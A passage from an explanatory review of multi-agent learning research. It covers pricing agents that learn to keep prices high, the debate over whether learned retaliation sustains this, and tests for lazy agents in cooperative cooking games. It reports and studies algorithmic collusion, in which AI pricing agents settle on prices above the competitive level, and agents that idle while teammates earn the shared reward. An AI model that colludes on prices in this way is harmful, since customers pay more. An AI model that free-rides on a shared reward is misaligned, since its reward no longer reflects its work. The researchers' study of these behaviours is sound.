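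Two agents can pass such a test without sharing a code, as some pairs did in *Successful Misunderstandings*. The agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver, which is in another room and opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did. In about 40% of 1,000 repetitions, the pair coordinated perfectly even though the receiver never took the action that the sender would have taken on receiving the same signal.

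A pair of agents can use a different code in each direction. Suppose X means red when Ann sends it and green when Bob sends it, and each responds correctly to the other. Every exchange succeeds, and changing any message would change the response, so the pair would do well on tests of both signalling and listening. Such pairs fail with strangers because a newcomer who receives X from both of them can't respond correctly to each. Groups of three that mixed freely from the start almost always avoided the problem, since each agent had to understand two senders at once, which forced them to use the same code.

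## Pricing agents: learned retaliation or a by-product of joint training?

Two programs that learn to set prices in the same simulated market usually settle on prices well above the competitive level. If a researcher forces one to cut its price, the other cuts its price too, and both soon return to their earlier prices. This is similar to how two signalling agents can coordinate perfectly with each other and still fail with agents they did not train with.

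This looks like retaliation, and the interpretation matters legally. Economists count high prices as collusion only when a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, meaning that each firm keeps its price high because a cut would bring losses later. Without such a scheme, the high prices may only mean that the programs have failed to learn a more profitable strategy.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

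Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the formula represents the option of buying from neither firm, and the 0.25 controls how readily customers switch. In a single period, the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge 1.473. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits:

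| Prices | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

So the firms face a social dilemma. Both prefer high prices to low ones, but each would gain in the short run by undercutting the other.

Each firm used its own tabular Q-learning agent, which chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. An agent's state consisted only of the two firms' previous prices, giving 225 states and 3,375 combinations of state and price. This short memory is enough for punishment because an agent can respond to the price its rival has just charged.

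In period t, an agent picked a random price with probability e^(−βt). In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so about 67% of prices were random after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training stopped once both agents' preferred prices had stayed the same in every state for 100,000 periods. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each setting.

### How high is high?

The collusion index places the average price p̄ on a scale from the Nash price to the monopoly price:

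Index = (p̄ − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. If the average price is 1.775, the index is 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67.

Calvano and colleagues put profits in the formula instead of prices, and their agents scored 0.85 on average. This score can't be compared directly with scores based on prices. If two firms both charge 1.775, they earn 0.322 each, which is 0.67 on the price scale but 0.87 on the profit scale, because profits change little near the monopoly price.

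### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs of agents and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. Both agents then went back to following their learned policies.

After one agent cut its price, the rival lowered its own in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. The agent that had made that cut gained at first, but in more than 95% of cases it lost more in the price war that followed, typically ending up with 3–4% less in discounted profits.

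A system can also return to its resting point without any punishment, as a ball in a bowl does after a push. Calvano and colleagues rejected this explanation because, after a small forced price cut, both agents cut further in the next period before prices rose again. If the agents had simply been returning to their resting point, prices would have started rising straight away.

Other evidence also suggested that the agents had learned to retaliate. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. So did agents that gave little weight to later profits. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor γ fell from 0.95 to 0.35. Across different learning settings, harsher punishments were correlated with higher profits (0.76). In about half of the main sessions, each agent played a best response to the other along the path they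 normally followed.

Many researchers have adopted this interpretation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit "penal code" and aims to prevent collusion by detecting and removing the punishments. This remedy works only if the punishments are what keep prices high.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Some learning programs reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible. In response to such findings, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguished genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the agents fail to find a profitable price cut.

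One experiment compared two ways of exploring in a simpler market, where the products are identical, each unit costs 1 and no customer will pay more than 2. Some agents explored at random, less and less often over time. Others started with value estimates that were far too high. Any price such an agent tries yields less than it estimated, so it switches to another until its estimates have fallen to realistic levels.

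Agents without memory should compete in this market. The random explorers did, almost always settling on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, but the agents with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. The same contrast appeared among agents that had a memory but gave little weight to future rewards. Random explorers charged high prices only when they had a memory and gave future rewards more weight, and in that case forced price cuts led to punishment.

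This is good evidence that the high prices of random explorers depend on memory and patience, but weaker evidence that a price cut would be unprofitable. An impatient agent values a cut mainly by the immediate profit, which it observes directly. A patient agent relies on its estimate of later profits, and it will avoid the cut if that estimate is low, even if the estimate is wrong.

### How prices could stay high without a threat

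One rival explanation is that the agents stop exploring too soon. According to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that fading exploration drives the cooperation and that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of learning.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that something like this can happen, in a paper first posted in 2025. Their firms explore for a fixed time and afterwards always choose the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose there is a price that earns each firm a profit of π per period when all of them charge it. Charging it forever is then worth π / (1 − γ). The firms will charge this price forever if two conditions hold when exploration ends:

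- Each firm's table ranks the price above all others, both in the current state and in the state where every firm has just charged it.
- In the state where every firm has just charged it, no other price has an estimated value above π / (1 − γ).

At a price of 1.775, π is 0.322 and π / (1 − 0.95) is about 6.4. If an agent's table lists the value of a price cut as 6.0, the agent won't cut its price, even if the cut's true value is 7.0, so it never corrects the estimate.

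A second theorem shows that this lock-in can arise even when all the estimates start at zero. The proof uses one sequence in which every firm happens to charge the high price throughout exploration, so no firm learns that undercutting is more profitable. The same argument works for the competitive price.

The theorem shows that lock-in is possible but doesn't show that it is common. With two firms and 15 prices, each firm has a 1 in 15 chance of picking the required price while all its estimates are zero. Unless the firms start at that price, their estimates are all zero in the first two periods, so the probability that both firms pick it in those two periods alone is 1 in 50,625. Other sequences can also end in lock-in, so the total probability is higher, but the proof doesn't show by how much. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would produce real punishment, so Q-learning does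 not rule it out.

Another explanation is that the agents' estimates move together. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, discusses work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza on "spontaneous coupling" between agents without memory. A Q-learning agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken. When two agents defect at once, each receives a low reward, and they may switch to cooperation together. The pair then alternates between periods of cooperation and defection, although neither agent can punish the other. This coupling requires low exploration, because an agent that explores more learns sooner that it can exploit a cooperator.

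Coupling also depends on timing. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies firms that change their prices at separate random times. With this timing, agents without memory stopped colluding, but agents that could see their rival's current price continued to collude. Coupling is therefore unlikely to fully explain collusion among agents that respond to prices.

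A third possibility is that each agent has adapted to one partner. Calvano and colleagues found evidence of this when they matched agents from different sessions and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a later study with 20 possible prices, Eschenbaum and colleagues switched learning off before rematching agents, and the new pairs priced competitively on average.

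Two agents that have adapted to each other may also be punishing each other, since they could have learned a way of punishing that only works between them. Researchers need to apply several tests to the same pairs to distinguish punishment from adaptation alone.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, did this with 1,024 pairs. They used the same market and price grid, trained each pair from its own seed for two million steps, and froze the policies before testing them.

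They first confirmed the original findings. The average collusion index was 0.668. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both agents returned to the prices or repeating cycle of prices they had settled on before.

Next, they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. That agent loses sales and its rival benefits, so the rival has nothing to deter. Yet in 960 pairs the rival then cut its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices later recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern in an earlier study.

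An agent that cuts its price after a rival's price rise could still be punishing the rival, because a scheme can defend an agreed price by reacting to any departure from it. Calvano and colleagues made this point in 2023 but still called the behaviour puzzling. Since agents also cut prices after a rise, a price cut does not by itself show that an agent has recognised an attempt to undercut it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each agent with a scripted punisher, a program that charges a cooperative price until its opponent undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever. They started the game at the cooperative price because, from a random starting price, the program might count the first move as undercutting. Of the 2,048 trained agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the punisher within four periods and never returned to cooperation.

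This is good evidence that the agents have no general understanding of punishment. It is weaker evidence about how they behave with their own partners, because they had never trained with a partner like the punisher. The test in which Barton and colleagues replaced a predator with a pendulum has the same limitation. If the punisher's price differs from the one an agent is used to, an agent that really does punish departures would also cut its price, and so start the price war itself.

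They also compared each agent's replies to its rival's price with the replies that would earn the most profit in a single period. The average rank correlation was only 0.18. This test is the least informative, because a punishing agent gives up short-run profit and so shouldn't match those replies closely.

### How often do random tables recover?

The return to the old prices is weaker evidence of a learned scheme than it had seemed, because two frozen agents with a one-period memory form a very simple system. Each of the 225 price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so the prices must eventually settle at a fixed pair or repeat in a cycle.

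Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the path of prices from every starting point. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents (89%), all 225 states led to the same fixed pair of prices or the same cycle, so prices will recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

To find out how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built a null model of 1,024 pairs with random tables and disturbed them in the same way:

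| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Exact return to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| States that lead to the main resting point | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Prices returned in 70% of trials even with random tables, which contain no strategy, so a return is weak evidence of punishment. Training made prices return faster and more reliably, and settle at a higher level.

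The null model also weakens the argument from overshooting. A table can map any pair of prices to any other pair without passing through the prices in between, so a small cut can lead to a much lower price even if the table is random.

However, recovery from every state is not evidence against punishment either. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier follow "win-stay, lose-shift": cooperate if both made the same choice last time, and otherwise defect. After one player defects, both defect once and then both cooperate again. This pair recovers from every possible state within two rounds, like most of the trained pricing pairs. Yet the players do punish defection, since a player who defects earns 4 + 1 = 5 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting more often doesn't help.

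Learning programs can find rules like this. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a Q-learning algorithm that converged to a one-period punishment, which made it more profitable for a competitor to cooperate than to deviate. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* identifies a way for win-stay, lose-shift to persist even when exploration doesn't fade to zero.

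The 225-state tables are also large enough to encode punishment, so if the trained agents lack a punishment rule, table size is not the reason. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same format. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second is triggered the same way but then charges the Nash price permanently, using its own last price to record that punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut them for five periods, the first policy punished it for exactly five periods and the second never stopped.

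### Frozen agents meet strangers

The researchers then paired frozen agents from different training runs 2,000 times. Melting Pot also tests frozen agents with partners they did not train with, but here both agents in each new pair had learned to keep prices high. The average index fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level.

The collapse does not seem to come from a disagreement about the right price, in which an agent used to 1.70 could treat a partner's 1.85 as a deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked at matches between agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index in those matches was just as low, at 0.138.

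The agents must therefore depend on something more specific than the price level, most likely the way a particular pair returns to it. Neither agent can reproduce the high prices with a new partner unless it learns again. This fits the overfitting account very well, but the original partners may still deter each other, because a threat can work between them without working on a new partner.

### Why one cut fails but a plan succeeds

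The most direct way to test a threat is to check whether ignoring it is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original calculation and found that a one-period price cut was not profitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the agent that cut its price gained 0.035 in that period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

They then allowed the agent to plan. With the partner's policy frozen, the partner is part of the environment, and the agent faces a problem with 225 states and 15 choices in each, small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The solution is the agent's best response to that partner.

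The best response earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average, and up to 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response to their partner. One of the 1,024 pairs was a Nash equilibrium, with both agents playing a best response.

These results are compatible because the one-period test forces the deviating agent's price only once, after which its learned policy sets prices again. Under that policy the agent joins the price war, so its own behaviour causes part of the loss. Calvano and colleagues had noticed that the deviating agent seemed to take part in its own punishment.

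An invented example shows how a plan can avoid this. Suppose each agent normally earns 10 per period. If one agent cuts its price, it earns 14 once, and the two learned policies then go through four periods of low prices in which it earns 7 per period. The total is 14 + 28 = 42 over five periods, compared with 50 for leaving the price alone, so the cut is unprofitable. But suppose the partner's table has a flaw that makes it return to its high price immediately if the agent charges a certain price in the first of the low-price periods. The learned policy never chooses that price, but a planner can. It can then cut again and repeat the sequence of 14 and 7 indefinitely, which averages 10.5 per period, more than the 10 it would earn by leaving the price alone.

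The result seems to contradict the earlier finding that about half of the sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along their usual path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the two studies measured different things. As they read the original procedure, it tests whether an agent could profit by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy, and only in the states that a pair normally visits. If no single change is profitable in *any* of the 225 states, a longer series of changes cannot be profitable either. But a longer series can lead to states off the usual path, and Calvano and colleagues reported that agents very rarely played optimally in every state.

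The sizes of the effects are also compatible on this reading. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steps of an infinite-horizon plan have a combined weight of 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so an average improvement of 0.9% per step would add up to a gain of about 17.5%. In the original study, agents fell short of the best choice by an average of 1.8% across all states.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither agent tries the deviations that would be profitable. They attribute this to fading exploration. The pair visits fewer and fewer states, and the rest of each agent's table keeps its initial values or reflects only a few visits. This is close to the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe, except that here the agents react to a simple price cut in a way that usually makes it unprofitable.

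### What the audit leaves standing

The audit leaves the finding of high prices intact. The prices appeared reliably, and customers would pay them whatever the mechanism. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also accept that the rival's reaction may discourage a naive, one-period price cut. They object to calling this reaction a scheme that enforces the price, because it fails against a firm that plans ahead.

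The seriousness of that objection depends on who might deviate. No agent in the simulation could calculate an exact best response, because that requires knowing the partner's entire table. A less demanding test would be to train a new Q-learning agent against each frozen partner, as Atif and Atif did with their prey. If the new agent found most of the 17.5%, an ordinary learner could exploit the weakness. If it settled on the high price again, the partner's reaction would be a stronger deterrent than the exact calculation suggests.

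The 17.5% is also not a forecast of what a deviating firm could earn for long, because the partner was frozen. In a market where both programs continue to learn, a partner that keeps losing sales will change its policy. Such changes can happen quickly. In the 2020 study, the rematched agents regained most of their profits without any random exploration, and reached the original level when the researchers switched exploration back on. This recovery makes it less likely that the high prices were an accident of one training history, although exploration would have to continue indefinitely to show that high prices can survive it.

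The sample also has limits. All the agents used tables and faced the same demand, the same 15 prices and the same discount factor. The main population trained for a fixed two million steps, restarting from random prices every 10,000 steps, whereas the original agents trained without restarts until their policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the tests with only five pairs trained in the original way. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best response gained 10.4% on average. The smaller gain suggests that some of the 17.5% came from stopping training too early, but five pairs are too few to estimate how much.

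A finer price grid also tests the mechanism. If the agents rely on a small, well-practised set of states, adding prices should make coordination harder, because the same amount of training has to cover more states. With two million steps, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

The prediction was right, but the finest grids hardly test what agents learn. With 200 prices, a table has 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million entries, four times the number of training steps, so an agent can't have tried most of them. The pairs of agents also ended with almost identical prices, which suggests that the initial values, not the agents' experience, determined the outcome. Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until they were stable and found a profit gain of 70%. If both firms charge the same price, this gain corresponds to about 0.49 on the price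 scale, twice the figure in the audit. Training for longer as the number of prices increases would show whether coordination depends on the grid.

### A faster learner and an easier test

Agents with neural networks might do better, since they can apply what they learn at one price to similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested this in the same market with the soft actor-critic algorithm. An actor network turns the last pair of prices into a range of likely new prices, and a critic network estimates how profitable each price will be. The agents can choose any price within the limits, and the algorithm keeps them exploring by maintaining a certain amount of randomness, which can be greater in unfamiliar states.

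Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, while the original agents trained for about a million. The average profit gain was about 30%. Two firms that set their prices at random would reach about 40%, so these agents were far from a full cartel. If both firms charged the same price, a gain of 30% would mean a price of about 1.56, or only 0.19 on the price scale.

To test whether agents punished price cuts, Frick froze the actors, removed their randomness and forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The cut did not raise that agent's profit in 36% of cases. The paper's abstract says that high prices are "mutual best responses" in 36% of simulations, but the figure counts individual agents, not simulations, and covers only one kind of deviation.

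The studies ran these tests on trained pairs:

| Test | Calvano and colleagues | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Frick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-period cut fails to pay | Over 95% | 92% | 36% |
| Longer deviations | Five-period cuts, with similar price paths | Exact best response gains 17.5% | 83% of the cuts that failed also fail over five periods |
| Agents meet strangers | Profit gain falls from 85% to about 20%, then recovers (learning on) | Index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 (learning off) | Not tested |

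The 36% does not contradict the audit. Both studies used the forced one-period price cut, although Frick's percentage weights earlier and later profits equally. The tabular agents passed this test far more often than Frick's did, yet nearly all of them failed the stricter one. Frick's check of five-period cuts is useful, but it repeats the same low price five times, while a best response can choose a different price in every period.

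The 36% is also not evidence that the agents had learned to punish, because the cut failed to raise profits in 41% of cases after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Agents had little extra profit to protect at that point, and a cut changed their profits so slightly that the sign of the result was almost arbitrary. Even at the end of training, the median gain from a cut was only 0.003%.

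The price paths are more informative. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price for one period and then both prices gradually rose. But Frick selected these runs because the cut was unprofitable, and when prices start above the competitive level, a cut is usually unprofitable only if the rival reacts. Some reaction was therefore to be expected. About 20% of the simulations where the cut was profitable showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to deter the cut.

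One run that Frick mapped in detail comes closer to a graduated punishment. Prices returned to their high level after a small deviation but settled near the Nash price after a large one. Most of the tabular pairs could not behave like this, because all their states led back to the same resting point. Other runs had one or two resting points, and counting those with two would show whether this response was typical.

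The audit's tests would work on these agents with small changes. Frick leaves rematching to future work, and the 100 trained pairs would be enough for it. An exact best response is harder to calculate when prices are continuous, but a researcher could approximate it on a fine grid of prices or train a new soft actor-critic agent against each frozen one. If the new agent earned clearly more than the frozen agent's original partner, the high prices would not be mutual best responses. If many new agents, trained for a long time from different seeds, could not improve on the original partner's earnings, that would be good evidence that Frick's agents had learned a threat that works.

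## Cooking games: finding out which teammates contribute

When agents share a reward, a high reward doesn't prove that every teammate is contributing, because one agent can do most of the work while another does little. Researchers call an agent that does little a lazy agent. Cooking games are useful for studying this problem because the kitchen's layout determines whether the cooks need each other.

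### One busy cook and one waiting cook

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) trains small language models to play three games. In one of them, Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook the soup, fetch a dish for it and deliver it. The models choose from a menu of short tasks, such as picking up an onion, and ordinary code computes the movements. Both cooks use the same language model, but each has its own small set of additional weights, and training changes only those weights.

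In a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate halves and each can make soup alone. The trained pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per episode, up from 0.2 before training. One cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time, while the other chose to wait about 72% of the time. Neither passed anything across the counter. Mao and Perrault conclude that one agent did the whole job while its partner idled.

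The training method could produce such a pair. It compares several practice episodes and makes both cooks more likely to repeat their choices from the productive ones. Suppose six episodes produce 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 soups. If one cook spent the five-soup episode waiting, it will learn to wait more, because it receives the same credit as its partner.

### The solo test

Mao and Perrault tested whether the cooks needed each other by running each one alone in the same kitchen. The cooks delivered 4 and 2 soups on their own, so both had learned the full task. The team's reward therefore made them look more cooperative than they were, since they had earned it without any hand-offs.

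The researchers also trained a pair in Forced Coordination, a kitchen with the ingredients in one half and the pots and serving window in the other:

| | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Can one cook make soup alone? | Yes | No |
| Soups delivered by the pair | 6.80 ± 1.89 | 7.57 ± 1.16 |
| Soups delivered alone | 4 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Hand-offs over the counter | None | Necessary for every soup |

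Someone who saw only the pairs' scores would think the two teams cooperated about equally well. The Forced Coordination layout rules out solo deliveries, so we can't learn anything about the agents from the zeros there. The evidence of coordination in that layout is the pair's 7.57 soups, which required hand-offs.

The solo scores also cast doubt on the claim that the waiting cook was idle. If one cook did everything, the pair should deliver about as many soups as that cook does alone. The better soloist delivered 4, but the pair delivered 6.8, slightly more than the two solo scores combined. The waiting cook may therefore do useful work when it isn't waiting. Both cooks can reach the same pots, so they could even be cooperating without the counter, with one loading the onions and the other delivering the soup. The waiting cook may also spend less than 72% of its time waiting, because the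 72% is a share of its choices and a wait may take less time than a walk across the kitchen.

Alternatively, the busy cook may play worse alone because it always had a partner in training. Keeping the second cook in the kitchen but making it wait at every step would reduce this problem. If the pair still delivered nearly 7 soups, the second cook was idle. Recording which cook loaded and which delivered each soup would show whether they cooperated through the pots.

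### When doing nothing, or eating nothing, helps the team

The same training method produced a clearer division of labour in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Of seven agents, three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. A count of apples would make the cleaners look lazy, although the eaters depended on them. Mao and Perrault call the agent that hardly moved a "helper", but they don't report what happens when it is removed, so it could equally be a lazy agent.

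The three eaters' apples add up to about 175, almost twice the team's reported average of 93, so the counts may come from a longer episode or an unusually good one. The researchers checked who took which role in only one training run.

The roles depended on the agents' design as well as on the game. When all seven agents shared one set of additional weights, they behaved alike and collected almost no apples. When each had its own weights but wrote commands freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples and the team averaged about 60. The agents reached a stable division of labour, which Clean Up rewards, only when each had its own weights and chose commands from a menu.

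In Harvest, Mao and Perrault interpret waiting as restraint. In the trained team, about two agents harvested while the other five waited, and an average of 2.5 of the six apple patches survived to the end. The untrained model stripped all six by about halfway through. The trained team also ate more apples (98 against 77), so the reward was less flat than the study suggests.

But five agents that had learned to do nothing because they share the team's reward would produce the same record as five that were holding back to protect the patches. Placing each waiting agent alone among plentiful apples would help separate the two explanations, since an agent that waits only to protect the patches should start to harvest.

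### Counting the ways that agents help each other

A more direct approach is to count how often one agent's work makes another's possible. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes each action in Overcooked by what it requires and what it changes. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has made the second possible. The pair of actions counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a completed soup and the cooks are not just passing it back and forth.

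The researchers applied this count to agents that other groups had designed to work with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, two kinds of agent, COLE and HSP, each earned 120 points when paired with copies of themselves. Despite the equal scores, the COLE pair had 10.2 constructive interactions and the HSP pair had 1.8.

With human partners, the correlation between reward and constructive interactions was only 0.19 in this kitchen, but 0.81 in the forced kitchen, where cooperation was necessary. The higher correlation is less informative than it looks, because the rules there make reward practically a count of hand-offs. The best teams in the forced kitchen earned 100 to 120 points with 20 to 25 constructive interactions. At 20 points per soup, as in Mao and Perrault's game, that is about four interactions per soup, which matches handing over three onions and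 a dish.

Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE agents ignored 89% of these onions, and HSP agents ignored all of them. The HSP teams also received no reward, which suggests that the HSP agents could not work around this partner at all, rather than just preferring to work alone.

A count of interactions does not show whether either cook responds to the other. One cook could put onions on the counter out of habit while its partner picks up whatever is there. To find out, researchers need to change what an agent observes about its partner.

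### Policies that act through named facts

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, proposed a network that makes this kind of intervention easy. A concept bottleneck policy first converts an agent's observation into estimates of facts that a person can read, called concepts, and then chooses an action from those estimates alone:

observation → concepts → action

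In the cooking game, the concepts include each agent's position and orientation, whether it is carrying a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the pot has cooked. During training, the simulator supplies the correct values. The network minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much those errors matter. Accurate concepts earn the agent no extra reward in the game.

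A researcher can test whether a cook relies on its teammate by freezing the policy and overwriting only the cook's estimates about the teammate, for example with zeros. If the team's reward falls, the cook's actions depended on those estimates.

Grupen extended this work in a 2023 thesis, using three Melting Pot games. In a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, some trained pairs divided the work and others cooked separately. Overwriting the teammate concepts caused a collapse in reward for a pair that divided the work and had no effect on a pair that didn't. In another kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items across, and there the reward fell almost to zero for every trained pair. (The thesis plots these results without printing most of the numbers.)

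We can use the same method to look for lazy agents. Overwriting an agent's estimates about *itself* should ruin its work, so if the team's reward doesn't change, the agent probably wasn't contributing. The reward fell sharply for a pair in which both cooks worked, slightly for a pair in which only one was productive but both used the same area, and not at all for a pair in which one never moved. Grupen takes a smaller drop to mean a lazier agent. But an unproductive cook that no longer knows where it is may start getting in its partner's way, which would lower the reward even if the cook had contributed nothing.

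In Capture the Flag, one red agent appeared to be an attacker, because overwriting its estimates of either flag or any player hurt the team. Its partner appeared to be a defender, because the team did worse only when the partner's estimates of itself, its home flag or one opponent were overwritten. Recordings of the game confirmed both roles.

### Does "orientation" really mean orientation?

When Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time for a pair that coordinated, only overwriting orientation had an effect. It is odd that an agent would rely on which way its partner is facing but not on the partner's position or what the partner is carrying.

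The reward may have fallen because the overwritten value was unlike anything the network had seen in training. To test this, Grupen replaced the estimates with typical ones for directions the partner often faced, and the reward still fell. This makes the explanation less likely, though a familiar direction can still be unfamiliar in combination with the partner's position.

Grupen also trained new agents without the orientation concept. Their coordination depended mainly on whether the partner had soup, which Grupen takes as evidence that agents rely on narrow, brittle conventions.

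Leakage could produce the same results. The network passes on numerical estimates rather than single words such as "north", and small differences in those numbers can carry information unrelated to orientation. If the network encoded useful information in the orientation estimate, overwriting that estimate would remove the information too. Without an orientation concept, the network could encode the information somewhere else.

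The thesis tested for leakage by replacing every estimate with the correct value. The reward fell only slightly, so most of the useful information matched the labels. However, this test used agents from Clean Up, not the cooks whose reliance on orientation was surprising. Correct values might also improve an agent's decisions enough to hide some of the loss. Giving the cooks the correct orientation would be a simple check. If their reward stayed about the same, they were probably using orientation itself.

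The choice of concepts also limits what the test can find. Two cooks may divide the work by watching the pot, with one loading it and the other collecting the soup when it is ready. Overwriting their estimates about each other might then have no effect. Conversely, a cook may need its partner's position only to avoid collisions. Overwriting its estimate of that position would then lower the reward even though the two share no work.

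An intervention can also affect agents that don't depend on each other. In Clean Up, Agent 1 used pollution and the orientation of Agent 4, a cleaner, to decide when to collect apples. Overwriting some of Agent 1's concepts removed this information, and Agent 1 collided with Agent 2. This hurt both agents, which made them look as if they had been coordinating. Grupen found the actual cause by comparing the effects of many interventions and watching the game.

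Finally, the bottleneck changes the agent under study. The concept loss trains a cook to track its partner even if reward alone would not have, so an ordinary network in the same kitchen might coordinate less, or differently.

For λ up to 0.5, the agents earned about as much reward as agents trained without the concept loss. Above 0.75, reward began to fall, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero everywhere except in the basic kitchen. The comparison agents had the same architecture, including the narrow concept layer, so these results show how the concept loss affects reward but not how the layer does. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a similar project, reports that concepts made learning faster and more stable.

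### Studying a network after training

Some researchers prefer to keep the architecture unchanged and study the network after training, as in the t-SNE maps of simulated predators. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that interpretable designs are often too rigid for large systems and can reduce performance. Researchers also can't use such designs to explain agents that already exist. They can, however, intervene on a trained network through activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one situation into another.

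This avoids changing the agent, but nobody knows in advance what the internal activity means. Poupart and colleagues accept that such methods can produce convincing illusions and often predict little. They argue for a research programme and report no experiments of their own.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) applied this approach to Overcooked, using simple probes trained to read a partner's traits, such as speed and competence, from an agent's memory. The comparison agents included one without memory, one trained with a single partner, and one that had met many partners but could not influence them. These controls help show which conditions lead an agent to store information about its partner.

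As in hide-and-seek, researchers need an intervention to show whether the agent uses this information. They could use activation patching to replace part of the agent's memory with activity from an episode with a slower partner, then check whether the agent does more of the work.

Other recent methods examine only behaviour. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) tests whether information about one agent improves predictions of another's actions beyond those based on the second agent's own history. Its null model shuffles the order of each agent's actions within an episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks any link between agents. The test can still mistake a shared cause, such as a pot that both cooks are watching, for a link between them.

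In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They had a different language model read transcripts of the games and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's activity into many features, each active only occasionally. The features therefore describe what the player wrote rather than how its own network worked.

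To check the resulting descriptions, the researchers asked a language model to judge which of two excerpts came from later in training. Telling the model about a group of related features significantly improved its accuracy for 26 of 29 groups. Descriptions that another language model had written from summaries of the games helped in only 3 of 14 cases, although three experts had rated them the most helpful. Explanations that experts find helpful may therefore predict very little. The study covered only two training runs, one in which the player improved and one in which it did not.

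### Removing one agent for one step

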